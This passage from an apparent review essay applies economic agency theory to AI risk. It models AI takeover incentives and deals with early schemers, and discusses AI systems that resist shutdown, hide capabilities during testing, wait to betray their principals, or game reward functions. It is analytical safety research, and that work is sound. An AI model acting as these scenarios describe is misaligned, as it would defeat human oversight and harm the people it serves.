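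That seems doubtful for broad groups. "The lights stay on and nobody has touched the safety limits" describes countless outcomes, and a capable system could nearly always bring about one of them, even if it had little chance of producing any particular one. If p is close to 1, the minimum in the numerical example falls from 4 million bits to 4. LeCun's view is in effect that a few simple terms can pick out broad groups of safe outcomes. The theorem doesn't refute this, but it implies that he and his critics would have to disagree about whether simple terms can do so.

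Another of their results, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. If the designer limits how far the system can depart from harmless behavior, even a reward function with very little information can produce better results than the contemporary value. Developers already do something like this when they keep a language model close to its original version during training, or stop training early. A designer who understood the theorem could therefore limit the system's capabilities, much as the suspicious principal in the worked example offers no bonus, but a more limited system is also less useful.

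It isn't clear how much of this applies to current AI systems. Marklund and colleagues say their results cover any objective that modern industrial development produces. But they note that developers often stop training early and then deploy a system that no longer learns, and that such a system isn't explicitly maximizing an objective. They leave for future work whether it might behave as though it were. They also leave open how much safer it would be to keep correcting the objective while the system is in use.

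Carroll reaches the opposite conclusion from Marklund and colleagues about agents whose actions nobody can predict, mainly because they make different assumptions about measurement. Carroll's principal can measure real output and gives the agent a share of it, so an agent that does well for itself also does well for the principal. Marklund's designer can only score outcomes approximately, and a sufficiently capable system will search for outcomes where the score is wrong.

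## Pay and outside options

Carroll's contract protects the principal by giving the agent a share of what it produces, so the contract has no effect on an agent that doesn't want a share. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson expect AI systems to work for people without wages, because they do so by default. But Carlier and Davidson doubt this would change the models much, since a system could earn extra computing power to use for its own purposes, which would be its agency rent.

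### What it takes to earn a rent

Compute that a system uses to do its job is an input, like a carpenter's timber, not a wage. In the worked example, a bonus of 20 units of compute would motivate the agent only if it had a goal of its own that the compute would help it achieve.

Many AI systems may have no such purpose. Suppose training has made a system do the job properly, and it needs no compensation for effort. The principal pays nothing and keeps 80. The system earns no rent, so it can't grow rich in the way Hanson and Christiano describe. But if training taught it to do the job slightly wrong, no bonus would change its behavior. Replacing money with compute is reasonable for a system that has ambitions beyond its task. For other systems, the switch to unpaid work matters more than Carlier and Davidson suggest, because it removes both the rent and the principal's means of control.

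The system must also be able to use what it earns. Saved compute is worthless to a system whose owner switches it off after each job, but such a system could still work for something it wants to happen later. If it wanted more paperclips to exist, it might work in return for people's promise to make some after switching it off, provided it believed them.

In a footnote, Carlier and Davidson suggest studying slaves who earned rents, since people will at first own AI systems. The worked example shows how an owned agent can earn a rent. Suppose a client hires the agent from an owner who takes half of any bonus. The agent works only if it keeps 20 after a success, so the client has to offer 40. On average, the client pays 32 and keeps 48, the owner gets 16, and the agent still earns its rent of 4. If the owner took more than 73%, the client would do better to offer no bonus. If the owner tried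 to take the whole bonus, the agent would idle and the owner would get nothing. However, the owner of an AI system can try to retrain it to work without a bonus, which no slaveholder could do.

Some economic models leave out wages. In work on optimal delegation, the principal decides which actions to allow and the agent chooses among them. Carlier and Davidson compare this to "boxing", or confining an AI system so that it can do only certain things. They don't expect these models to help, because the models assume that the confinement works, which is the point in dispute.

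### Unknown alternatives

The standard model also assumes that the principal knows the agent's outside option and that it does the principal no harm. Hanson's critics could have attacked this assumption, but Carlier and Davidson don't list it among the difficulties they raise. They come closest when they discuss agreements that last because both sides value future dealings. They doubt that AI systems too powerful for the police or the army to restrain would gain much from dealing with people, since such systems could copy themselves to do the work, coerce people into doing it, or cooperate with other AI systems. These are all outside options, but Carlier and Davidson don't call them that, so the objection is partly a reconstruction.

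It combines two problems, ignorance and harm, which have very different consequences. Suppose the agent could gain either 10 or 50 elsewhere, with equal chances, and only the agent knows which. Its expected pay must cover that gain plus the 12 that effort costs, so it needs either 22 or 62. If the principal offers 22, the agent accepts only half the time and the principal keeps 58 when it does, for an expected 29. If the principal offers 62, the agent always accepts but the principal keeps only 18, so the lower offer is better for the principal. These figures hold even if effort is hidden, because a bonus that covers either outside option is also large enough to make the agent work.

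A principal who knew the agent's alternative would get 38 on average, 9 more than one who didn't. The difference is an ordinary business loss. The principal sometimes misses a worthwhile deal, but it never ends up worse off than if it had made no offer.

According to Martimort and Stole (2022), in *Participation constraints in discontinuous adverse selection models*, textbooks typically treat the outside option as the same for every agent. They credit Lewis and Sappington (1989), in *Countervailing incentives in agency problems*, with starting the study of contracts in which the outside option varies with the agent's type, or what the agent privately knows about itself. A capable agent usually wants to seem less capable, so that the principal will pay it more for work it finds easy. But if capable agents have better alternatives, an agent may want to seem more capable in order to demand more.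 Economists call these opposing motives countervailing incentives. Aguirre and Beitia (2017), in *Modelling countervailing incentives in adverse selection models*, describe an agent with such incentives as tempted to overstate or understate its private information, depending on what that information is.

Suppose the principal can observe effort but doesn't know whether it costs the agent 6 or 12, which are equally likely. The less capable agent, whose cost is 12, has an outside option of 0. The table shows what happens as the more capable agent's outside option improves.

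| Capable agent's outside option | Principal's best offer | Who accepts | Who earns a rent | Principal's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | both | capable agent, 6 | 68 |
| 6 | 12 | both | neither | 68 |
| 20 | 26 | both | less capable agent, 14 | 54 |
| 50 | 12 | less capable agent only | neither | 34 |

The rent first disappears and then goes to the less capable agent, which benefits because the principal can't distinguish it from an agent with better prospects. Eventually the principal stops trying to hire the capable agent. Jullien (2000) finds in *Participation constraints in adverse selection models* that, with a wider range of types, agents in the middle may earn no rent or get no contract.

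An AI system could have similar incentives when people test it. Christiano's influence-seeking systems would try to look harmless, but a system that hoped to be paid for good behavior might prefer to look dangerous.

### When refusal does harm

If a refusal costs the principal H, perhaps because the agent joins a rival or seizes some of the principal's property, the lower offer yields 29 − H/2 on average. The higher offer still yields 18, so it is better once H exceeds 22. If H is 100, for example, the lower offer would leave the principal with −21 on average. When the principal makes the higher offer, an agent whose outside option is only 10 collects a rent of 40, because the principal can't risk treating it as the less dangerous kind. A reliable test of the agent's alternatives would save the principal 20 on average.

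This removes the protection that the standard model gives a principal who can refuse to hire, because making no contract now yields −H instead of 0. Suppose the principal knows that the outside option is worth 100 to the agent. Expected pay must then be 112, which is 32 more than the work is worth, and the principal will still pay it if H is greater than 32. Even with perfect reasoning and foresight, the principal would be better off if the agent had never existed.

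A developer who hasn't yet built an AI system is safer, because a system that doesn't exist can't carry out any alternative. If the developer foresaw a loss of 32, it would build nothing and get 0. Similarly, the ruler in Gehlbach's model of coups can decide not to recruit an agent. People who have to deal with a system that someone else built don't have this choice.

Sometimes the agent's best alternative depends on the principal's downfall. In Zakharov's model of dictatorship, an unemployed subordinate may find work again once the dictator has lost power. Suppose a minister's job is worth 20 to him. If the dictator fell, a competent minister would have a 90% chance of an equally good job under the successor, and a mediocre one would have a 30% chance. The competent minister would therefore expect to lose 2 and the mediocre one 14, which gives the mediocre minister much more reason to keep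 the dictator in power. Zakharov finds that less competent subordinates are more loyal, and that dictators who care more about performance hire competent ones and rule for less time. By the same reasoning, an AI system that would still be useful in a world people no longer controlled has less reason to keep people in control.

In these examples, the principal makes the offer. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies the reverse case, in which the party with the harmful option sets the terms. Its main example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that someone else would get them. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons and received large payments from both countries. In 1994, these included $350 million in American economic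 aid and another $350 million for dismantling the weapons.

Suppose two countries each value a weapon at 10 and would each lose 30 if the other got it. The seller does best by keeping the weapon and charging each country almost 30. If one country refuses to pay, the seller sells the weapon to the other for about 10. Each country therefore pays to avoid what Jehiel and colleagues call its "worst fear", and the seller collects nearly 60 without selling anything. Both countries would be better off if neither took part. But if one stayed away, the other could buy the weapon for slightly less than 10, so a boycott would break down unless the countries could pay each other to keep to it.

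In standard auction models, a buyer who doesn't take part gets a fixed outside option. Here, that option depends on what the seller and the other buyers do, and a buyer can't "escape to the moon" to avoid the consequences. People who share a planet with a dangerous AI system are also unable to escape its effects.

The comparison also shows how much bargaining power matters. In the worked example, once H exceeds 22, the principal pays 62 however large H is, because 62 is enough to satisfy either kind of agent. If the agent made the take-it-or-leave-it offer instead, it could demand up to 80 + H, which is 180 when H is 100 and would leave the principal with −100. Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can commit to the announced procedure, including its threats, but an AI system might not be able to.

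### Paying AI systems not to rebel

If an AI system might be able to seize power, its outside option is valuable to it and harmful to people. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers paying such systems and letting them spend the money as they like, subject to some vetting. A misaligned system could then get some of what it wanted by cooperating, and it would lose all future payments if it rebelled and failed.

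An AI system might demand an enormous share of resources in return for not attempting a takeover. Forethought gives the example of a system that wants to maximize the expected number of paperclips and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. It would demand more than half of all resources. A system less willing to gamble would accept less. The table shows the smallest payment that would satisfy three different systems if a successful takeover would bring 1,000,000 units of resources and a failed one nothing. The easily satisfied system gets half of its maximum possible satisfaction from its first 100 units.

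| Chance that a takeover succeeds | System that values every unit equally | System whose satisfaction grows with the square root of its resources | Easily satisfied system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 11 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 250,000 | 100 |

Some aversion to risk is therefore not enough to make a powerful system accept a small share in return for peace. With a 50% chance of success, the square-root system would still demand a quarter of everything. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Making deals with early schemers* calls the case for deals "extremely strong" because some AI systems might have limited wants. The last column of the table supports this, but nobody knows which column future systems will resemble.

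In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and a co-author propose paying early schemers to reveal their misalignment and cooperate, which could help people prevent takeover attempts by later, more dangerous systems. Early schemers are AI systems that conspire against people but aren't yet powerful enough to have a reasonable chance of taking over. In a summary of the paper, the co-author comes close to stating the outside-option objection in full, writing that AI systems powerful enough to take over probably wouldn't accept such a deal, but early schemers "might not have other good options".

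Paying for confessions creates a problem like the rent of 40 in the worked example, because a harmless system could claim to be a schemer. The LessWrong comment suggests paying something for an admission and more for compelling evidence. This would limit the cost of false confessions, though skeptics might not accept the evidence.

Another objection is that an AI system may have little reason to trust the offer. *Being honest with AIs*, also from Redwood Research, points out that people have a great deal of control over what AI systems remember and perceive. A system offered a generous deal may suspect that it is being tested. If it thinks people are less likely to keep their promise than it is to succeed in a takeover, even a promise of all the world's resources would be a worse gamble than rebellion.

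*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favors deals that people can complete soon and that the AI system can verify, so that less depends on long-term promises. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* recommends that developers satisfy a system's cheap preferences as long as they don't catch it behaving dangerously. Suppose a system could gain 8 by misbehaving, and its developers would catch it half the time. It would have no incentive to misbehave if getting caught meant losing a steady benefit worth at least 16. If the system mainly wants high scores, that benefit might cost the developers almost nothing. The proposal makes an exception where satisfying a preference would make the system less useful or risk giving it more ambitious goals.

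All these proposals depend on having some idea of what the system wants. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, a journalist's account of the debate, is subtitled "What does an AI even 'want' anyway?" A developer who guesses wrong may offer compute to a system that has no use for it, or resources to one that will use them against people. Christiano feared that agency rents would create a rival to humanity, and deliberately paying a misaligned system could have the same effect.

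### Contract rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that the law let human-level AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for certain wrongs, as corporations already can. They aim to give AI systems a reason to keep the peace, and they don't base the proposal on consciousness or welfare.

Under current law, AI systems are the property of the companies that make them. A company will want to shut down or reprogram a system that shares only some of its goals, because a better-aligned replacement would be worth more. The system therefore has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to act first. Threatening it with further penalties would do little to deter it, because it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be switched off arbitrarily might not help either, since people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems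 became more capable.

Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whether or not the other attacks. The table gives invented payoffs for the AI system, and the payoffs for humans are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Humans stay peaceful | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI system stays peaceful | 10 | −100 |
| AI system attacks | 30 | −50 |

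Humans and AIs could not rely on a treaty to keep the peace, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue the other for breaking it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose ordinary bargains, such as compute in exchange for a cure for a deadly cancer. Each bargain benefits both sides, and a side that attacks gives up the bargains it could have made later.

Suppose the AI system earns a rent of 4 on each project it does for people. Once it does more than five projects, peace is worth more to it than the 30 it could gain by attacking. If people bargained so hard that the system gained nothing from trade, trade would give it no added reason to keep the peace. The rents that worried Christiano would thus give the system its reason to cooperate. If greater power raised its gain from attacking to 300, it would need at least 73 projects for peace to be worth more than attacking.

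Trade also removes only part of the danger. An AI system that expects people to attack still does better by attacking first, with a payoff of −50 instead of −100. With trade, both peace and war are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that catastrophic conflict could still arise in many ways.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal also requires people to have something AI systems want to buy. Carlier and Davidson doubted this, suggesting that powerful systems would copy themselves instead. Salib and Goldstein answer that trade could stay worthwhile even if AI systems became better than people at everything. Suppose an AI system can do 100 units of research or 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can do 1 unit of research or 1 repair. The system gives up 10 units of research for each repair it does. If it instead gives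 a person 5 units of research to do the repair, it saves 5 units, and the person ends up with 4 more than they would have produced by doing research.

This answer shows that trade can be better for the AI system than leaving people alone, but not that it is better than taking what they have. If the land and energy that support the person could produce more than 5 units of research an hour for the system, it would gain more by seizing them than by trading. A property right would prevent that only if someone could enforce it against the system.

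## Contracts that cannot be enforced

Most agency models assume that somebody enforces the contract. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* quotes the textbook *Contract Theory*, whose benchmark is a market economy where courts perfectly enforce any lawful agreement. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2019 that agency losses look modest only because of institutions like these.

In the worked example, the court makes the principal pay the promised bonus and stops the agent from keeping the proceeds. An agent that could keep them would work, take 80 on average and leave the principal with nothing. If it could also take the principal's other property, the principal would end up worse off than if it had never hired the agent.

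### Armstrong's reply to Hanson

Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers. Armstrong replied with examples of real child rulers. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector, the future Richard III, deposed him and probably had him killed. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the chief administrator deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. The Guangxu Emperor of China came to the throne as a small child, and the Empress Dowager Cixi, who had been his regent, later put him under house arrest. Armstrong added that advisers have overthrown plenty of adult rulers too.

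Armstrong thought Hanson had missed such cases by looking at economics instead of politics. In business, institutions punish serious betrayal, although some fraudsters escape. Rulers often have no such protection. Hanson's argument therefore also has to assume that institutions or rivals will stop AI systems from abusing their position. Armstrong doubted that people could count on this, but said the question needed separate study.

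Suppose the agent in the worked example would gain 300 by betraying the principal without being caught, but would lose the equivalent of 1,000 if a court caught it and sent it to prison. If the court catches 23% of traitors, betrayal is worth 0.77 × 300 − 0.23 × 1,000 = 1 on average. The agent does better by staying loyal and earning its rent of 4, and an economist would find an agency loss of only 4. If the court catches 22%, betrayal is worth 14, and the agent betrays the principal. The economist could not have predicted this from the small agency loss under the first court.

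One commenter objected that Armstrong had picked his examples from rulers who lost their thrones, so the examples couldn't show how common betrayal is. The commenter suggested comparing how often child and adult rulers fall, since the gap in judgment between ruler and adviser is wider when the ruler is a child. If children fell no more often than adults, that would be some evidence that a wider gap doesn't make betrayal more likely. Armstrong replied that he had used children mainly because Hanson had, and that his point was that economists rarely, if ever, count the overthrow of the principal as an agency problem. The commenter agreed that such overthrows fit poorly into economists' work.

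Nobody in the discussion gave figures for how often child or adult rulers fall from power, and the comparison would be hard to interpret anyway. A child inherits guardians he did not choose and can't dismiss, whereas an adult has often had time to appoint his own people. If children did fall more often, the cause might be a lack of choice rather than of judgment. Edward V could not refuse his guardians, while the standard model protects a principal by letting him refuse an agent.

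Hanson answered that a few such cases prove little about the average agent. Another commenter thought the relevant risk was that at least one powerful system would turn dangerous, whatever the average one was like. If each of 1,000 systems independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning dangerous, the chance that at least one would do so is 63%, even though the typical system would be very reliable. This matters only if one such system could do irreparable damage, which is a separate claim.

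Hanson also said that plenty of the agency literature does not assume enforceable contracts and accepts that norms matter. Watson (2021) supports him, writing in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* that almost all contracts rely on both outside enforcement and self-enforcement. Yet Hanson had told Rohin Shah that agency models usually leave out norms and laws. One reader explained how such models could still depend on institutions. A simple model may contain no courts, but economists may believe it describes real firms only because courts enforce their contracts. That reason for believing the model no longer holds where courts are powerless.

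### Would people stop using AI systems they couldn't control?

Carlier and Davidson agree that people can't enforce contracts with AI systems that become too powerful for human institutions to punish, perhaps because their abilities grow very quickly. But they find enforcement plausible when AI systems are about as capable as people, or when people use powerful AI systems to enforce contracts. They also make a stronger claim, which they credit to Ben Garfinkel, that people who couldn't hold AI systems to contracts would promptly notice and stop using the systems. If so, we should expect contracts to be enforceable wherever people use AI systems.

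As in the standard model, a principal with foresight and the freedom to refuse can't lose by delegating. If it foresaw the theft, it would hire nobody, so the lack of a court would cost it only the 64 it could otherwise have earned.

A commenter called the claim plausible but debatable. It assumes that people can learn by trial and error, which might not be possible if one system's abilities jumped suddenly, or if a system behaved well until it was strong enough to stop obeying. In the first part of Christiano's scenario, people are growing richer and may not want to stop. They might also know that they can't enforce contracts and carry on because the benefits exceed the losses. Disaster could then come from a rare event nobody had prepared for, from competition, or from harm to outsiders such as future generations. The commenter still thought that people's ability to notice the problem was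 some reason to expect enforcement.

People can notice that an agent breaches its contracts and still keep hiring it. Suppose the agent sometimes absconds, which costs the principal 100, and otherwise earns the principal the usual 64. The principal still gains on average from hiring if the agent absconds in fewer than 39% of projects. If it absconds in one project out of ten, the principal gains 47.6 per project on average. If each breach also did 1,000 worth of damage to other people, they would lose an average of 100 per project, about twice what the principal gained.

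### Motivation as a contract

Another commenter thought it was a mistake to imagine legal contracts. People delegate to computers by writing software, and they will probably delegate to AI systems by setting the systems' motivations. The "contract" is then the system's motivation. No court has to enforce it, because a system with a goal has reason to keep it. Changing the goal would make the original one less likely to be achieved.

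One complication, according to the commenter, is that a system might agree to change its goals as part of a bargain, for example by giving up the desire to steal from a partner who can't guard his belongings. Another is that the program might be too complicated for people to understand and might lead the system to rewrite itself to become smarter. One of the review's writers replied that motivation and enforcement both matter, and that an agency model would treat the system's motivation as its preferences and enforcement as a background assumption. He agreed that the enforcement problem was not a decisive objection to using agency theory.

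The commenter's argument is strongest for a system with exactly the motivation its developers intend, but such a system leaves no agency problem for a court to solve. A system with a slightly wrong goal would have just as much reason to protect that goal, and people who wanted to correct or replace the system would need some way to make it comply. Writing down the right goal is a separate difficulty, which economists would recognize as a problem of incomplete contracts.

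### Relational contracts

People often keep agreements that no court could enforce, because they want to go on dealing with each other. A shopkeeper who cheats a regular customer gains once and may lose years of business. Economists call such agreements relational contracts. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) modeled employment as a repeated game and found that the employer and worker must together be sufficiently better off continuing than separating. Halac (2012) explains that the value of the relationship limits what either side can credibly promise to pay.

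Suppose the worked example repeats every period, and that a breach ends the relationship for good. Let δ be the discount factor, which is what a gain next period is worth as a fraction of the same gain now. An agent that earns a rent of r each period will keep the agreement if

δr/(1 − δ) ≥ G

where G is its one-time gain from breach. The left side is the discounted value of all its future rents. With a discount factor of 0.95, future rents are worth 19 times the rent from one period, so a rent of 4 deters the agent from any breach worth up to 76. The principal can raise this limit by paying the agent more. The most it could offer is the whole surplus of 68, which would deter a breach worth up to 1,292.

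| Discount factor | Value of the future, in periods | Largest gain that a rent of 4 deters | Largest gain that the whole surplus of 68 deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 68 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 16 | 272 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 76 | 1,292 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 396 | 6,732 |

The principal also needs a reason to keep its word. If it refused to pay the bonus after a success, it would save 20 but give up 64 a period, which is worth 1,216, so its promise is credible. If it gave the agent the entire surplus, it would lose nothing by cheating. To remain trustworthy, it must keep about 1 per period for itself, which lowers the limit from 1,292 to 1,272.

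The condition helps quantify Carlier and Davidson's doubts about such agreements with very powerful AI systems. If a system could seize property worth 10,000, even the whole surplus would be too little at a discount factor of 0.95. The partnership would need either a surplus of about 526 each period or a discount factor of just over 0.993. A system that expected to run for centuries might well be that patient, so power alone doesn't rule out a relational contract.

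Their argument is stronger for systems that no longer need people. If the agent could earn 60 a period by having copies of itself do the work, it would lose at most 8 a period by ending the relationship, and the largest gain the principal could deter it from taking would fall to 152. If the agent could earn 68 or more on its own, the principal could not deter it at all. The peaceful trade that Salib and Goldstein propose between humans and AI systems has the same limit.

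A short future also weakens the agreement. Suppose both sides know that the developer will retire the system after ten periods. In the tenth, the principal has no reason to pay the bonus, so the agent idles. Since the tenth period will go this way whatever happens in the ninth, the principal has no reason to pay in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An unknown retirement date avoids this if another period is always likely enough.

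Halac studies what happens when the two sides don't both know what their relationship is worth. With AI systems, people might also not know what a breach is worth to the agent. Suppose the agent's gain from breach starts at 50 and grows by 3% a period as the agent becomes more capable, while its rent stays at 4. The agent does better by waiting for a larger gain than by breaching as soon as the gain passes 76, so it behaves well for 43 periods and breaches in the 44th, when the gain is about 178. A principal who didn't know about this growth would have 43 periods of apparent proof that the arrangement worked. Garfinkel's point depends on people's ability to learn from experience, which would not help in this case.

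### The guardianship dilemma

Political scientists have modeled the case that Carlier and Davidson suggested studying, in which guards turn on their rulers and no court can enforce the agreement between them. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) examines the old worry that an army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. McMahon and Slantchev report 260 coups between 1919 and 2004, which made up nearly 9% of all changes of leader. In dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes. These counts are better evidence than a few famous betrayals, but they don't show whether more capable generals rebel more often.

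Their model has three steps.

1. The ruler chooses a general and decides how many resources to give him. She knows how able he is and how much he benefits from the existing order.
2. The general stays loyal or attempts a coup, which costs him something whether or not it succeeds.
3. An outside threat arrives, such as a foreign army or a rebellion. Whoever is in power has to defeat it to enjoy the benefits of ruling.

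The chance of winning a fight depends on relative strength. An army of strength 4 defeats the ruler's own defenses, which have strength 1, with probability 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and an outside threat of strength 4 with probability 0.5. In McMahon and Slantchev's illustrations, ruling is worth 1, a loyal general's position is worth 0.25, and a coup lowers the general's payoff by 0.3. The table shows what a general with an army of strength 4 would do.

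| Strength of outside threat | Expected gain from loyalty | Expected gain from a coup | What the general does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 | 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.34 | rebels |
| 4 | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.10 | stays loyal |

A serious threat makes the general more loyal, because he would have to face it himself after a coup. This contradicts the usual view that serious threats endanger rulers by forcing them to build strong armies.

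If the ruler knows how large the threat is, coups never happen in the model, because she gives the general fewer resources whenever the ideal army would tempt him to stage one. Against a threat of strength 1, she would like an army of strength 3, but she stops at about 2.2, where he is just willing to stay loyal. This lowers her chance of defeating the threat from 75% to 69%.

Coups happen when only the general knows the size of the threat. If the ruler prepares for a threat of 4 and the real threat is 1, the general rebels. If she prepares for a threat of 1 and the real threat is 4, he stays loyal but has only a 35% chance of winning. With these figures, she should risk the larger army only if she is at least 96% sure that the threat is large.

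This result gives Hanson some support. Nobody enforces the general's promise to obey, yet a well-informed ruler never suffers a coup, because she can foresee one and deny the general the means to carry it out. Weak institutions therefore can't explain Armstrong's examples unless the principal is also mistaken about something or, like Edward V, unable to limit what the agent controls.

McMahon and Slantchev also find that the ruler should hire the most capable general available and limit his resources, because only the resources cost her money. This conflicts with Egorov and Sonin's view that rulers sometimes prefer less competent advisers. As evidence, which they describe as only suggestive, McMahon and Slantchev traced the careers of Iraq's high command after the war with Iran. Of the 25 members still alive, not counting Saddam Hussein, 19 had kept their posts or risen to better ones.

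For AI, similar advice would be to use the most capable system but limit its computing power, money and access to other machines. That requires knowing how capable the system is. In the example, the general is 16 times as effective as the ruler would be with the same resources, so she needs to give him only 0.14 units to create an army of strength 2.2. If she underestimated him and he were 32 times as effective, the army would have strength 4.4. Facing a threat of 1, he would rebel and overthrow her with probability 0.81. McMahon and Slantchev assume that the ruler can observe the general's ability but acknowledge that misjudging it could be dangerous. A system that hid its abilities during testing would put its developers in the position of a ruler who underestimates her general.

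The general's loyalty also depends on whether he shares the ruler's enemies. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that an army can betray a dictator without a coup, by failing to resist an uprising. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to save the old ruler. They are loyal only when a radical movement threatens the whole elite. Zakharov makes a similar point about competent ministers. An outside threat that keeps the general loyal might therefore not keep an AI system loyal if its owner's enemies could use the system just as well.

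### Monitoring and punishment

A coup is unlikely in a stable democracy, but officers can still resist instructions. Peter Feaver's 2003 book *Armed Servants* treats American civilian leaders as principals and the military as their agent. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* includes his statement of the problem, which is that the military must be strong enough to do anything civilians ask but obedient enough to do only what they authorize.

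In Feaver's model, officers either "work" or "shirk". Shirking can mean stalling or leaking plans to the press, as well as openly disobeying. Civilians decide how closely to monitor officers, and Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains that they tend to monitor less closely when monitoring costs more. Officers choose based on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish them for shirking.

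Suppose the agent in the worked example receives a flat wage of 12 and would lose 40 if the principal dismissed it. Effort costs 12, so the agent works as long as idling carries at least a 30% chance of dismissal. If the principal dismisses only half the idlers it catches, it has to catch 60% of them. If it dismisses fewer than 30%, the agent idles even under perfect monitoring, and the principal is left with 8, less whatever it spends on monitoring.

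Feaver uses this reasoning to explain friction between civilians and the military in the United States after the Cold War. Monitoring seemed less burdensome, officers expected less punishment, and the two sides disagreed more about what the military should do. His model predicts that close supervision and shirking can occur together under these conditions.

Detection does not always lead to punishment. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) compare two cases in which they see little doubt that a general was insubordinate. President Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur for defying him during the Korean War, but Colin Powell kept his post after obstructing President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly.

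Feaver's model applies fairly well to AI systems that people can still correct, replace or switch off, but it would not describe a system that could ignore its own dismissal. Truman could remove MacArthur because the rest of the army obeyed the president. That obedience is missing in Christiano's example of military leaders whose orders have no effect.

Using powerful AI systems to enforce contracts would raise the guardianship dilemma again, because people would need some way to control the enforcers. Rulers often create parallel forces to keep the army in check. McMahon and Slantchev cite work by the political scientist Jonathan Powell, who found that such measures make coups rarer and less likely to succeed. People could similarly divide enforcement among several AI systems, each able to stop the others. This would help only if the systems didn't join forces, and Hanson himself listed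 easy coordination among agents as one of the things that make agency problems worse.

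## Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make the most general case that contract theory applies to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They treat an AI system's reward function as its contract. Training produces behavior that scores well on this function. This version of the theory can apply even if the AI system earns no wages and no court can punish it.

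### From contracts to rewards

An ideal contract, which economists call a complete contingent contract, would specify the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts fall well short of this. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. This seemingly complete agreement doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

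Reward functions have similar gaps. OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it with the game's points. The designers didn't anticipate that it could score highly by circling a few targets without finishing the race.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the reasons for the two kinds of gap.

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why reward functions are misspecified |
|---|---|
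| People can't think of every contingency | Designers can't either, so the system has harmful side effects |
| Working out and drafting terms is costly | Engineering and design are costly |
| Nobody can describe a term clearly, or a court can't verify it | Nobody knows how to make a system learn it |
| The parties plan to renegotiate once they know more | Designers plan to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a court to settle disputes | Designers expect a third party to fill the gaps |
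| One side gains by leaving something out | Designers hide information from the system, or the system acts to preserve its reward |

The last row is the loosest parallel, because people don't bargain with machines over reward functions. But designers sometimes withhold information from a system, for example to help one trained in simulation cope with the real world. A more advanced system that expected people to rewrite its reward might also withhold information from them.

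Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Designers should therefore look for the best imperfect reward, just as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

### Whose goals the system has

The analogy has an obvious weakness, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise themselves. Human agents have their own goals and need incentives to put the principal's first, whereas an AI system's designers set its goal, so in principle that goal matches their own. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, draws the same distinction. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's condensed 2019 version omits this concession.

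On the incomplete-contract view, an AI system is given the goal its developers wrote down, which may differ from the one they intended. The developers can in theory correct any difference. But once training has begun, the system may do better on the goal it was given in ways that leave the developers worse off, which creates a conflict of interest.

This conflict is narrower than the one in the standard model. An employer's contract adds pay to the employee's existing goals, whereas a reward function determines the system's goals, so the system earns no rent. Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* describes a different relationship, in which an agent is someone you pay to assist you.

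The answer also assumes that training gives the system the goal stated in its reward function. Christiano's influence-seeking systems would score well on that function while pursuing a different goal. Because designers would not have chosen that goal, these systems would be more like human employees, and the standard model would fit them better.

### Weakly strategic systems

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system weakly strategic if it simply pursues a reward that differs from what people want. They think this already happens in many ordinary applications. A strongly strategic system might also rewrite its own reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people.

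For weakly strategic systems, "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" draws on two economic results. The first, about property rights, is that when a contract can't cover everything, someone must have the authority to decide what it leaves open. It is often best to give ownership to the side whose decisions on those open matters affect joint profit more. If that side is the agent, the principal should sell the business to the agent.

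For an AI system, the equivalent of owning the business is a reward based on everything that matters to the business. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system that tags photographs on a social network might also be rewarded for the network's size, advertising revenue and employee retention. Offensive tags would probably hurt all of these. But each measure is still imperfect, and fully selling the business to the system would mean giving it people's true values, which is the original problem.

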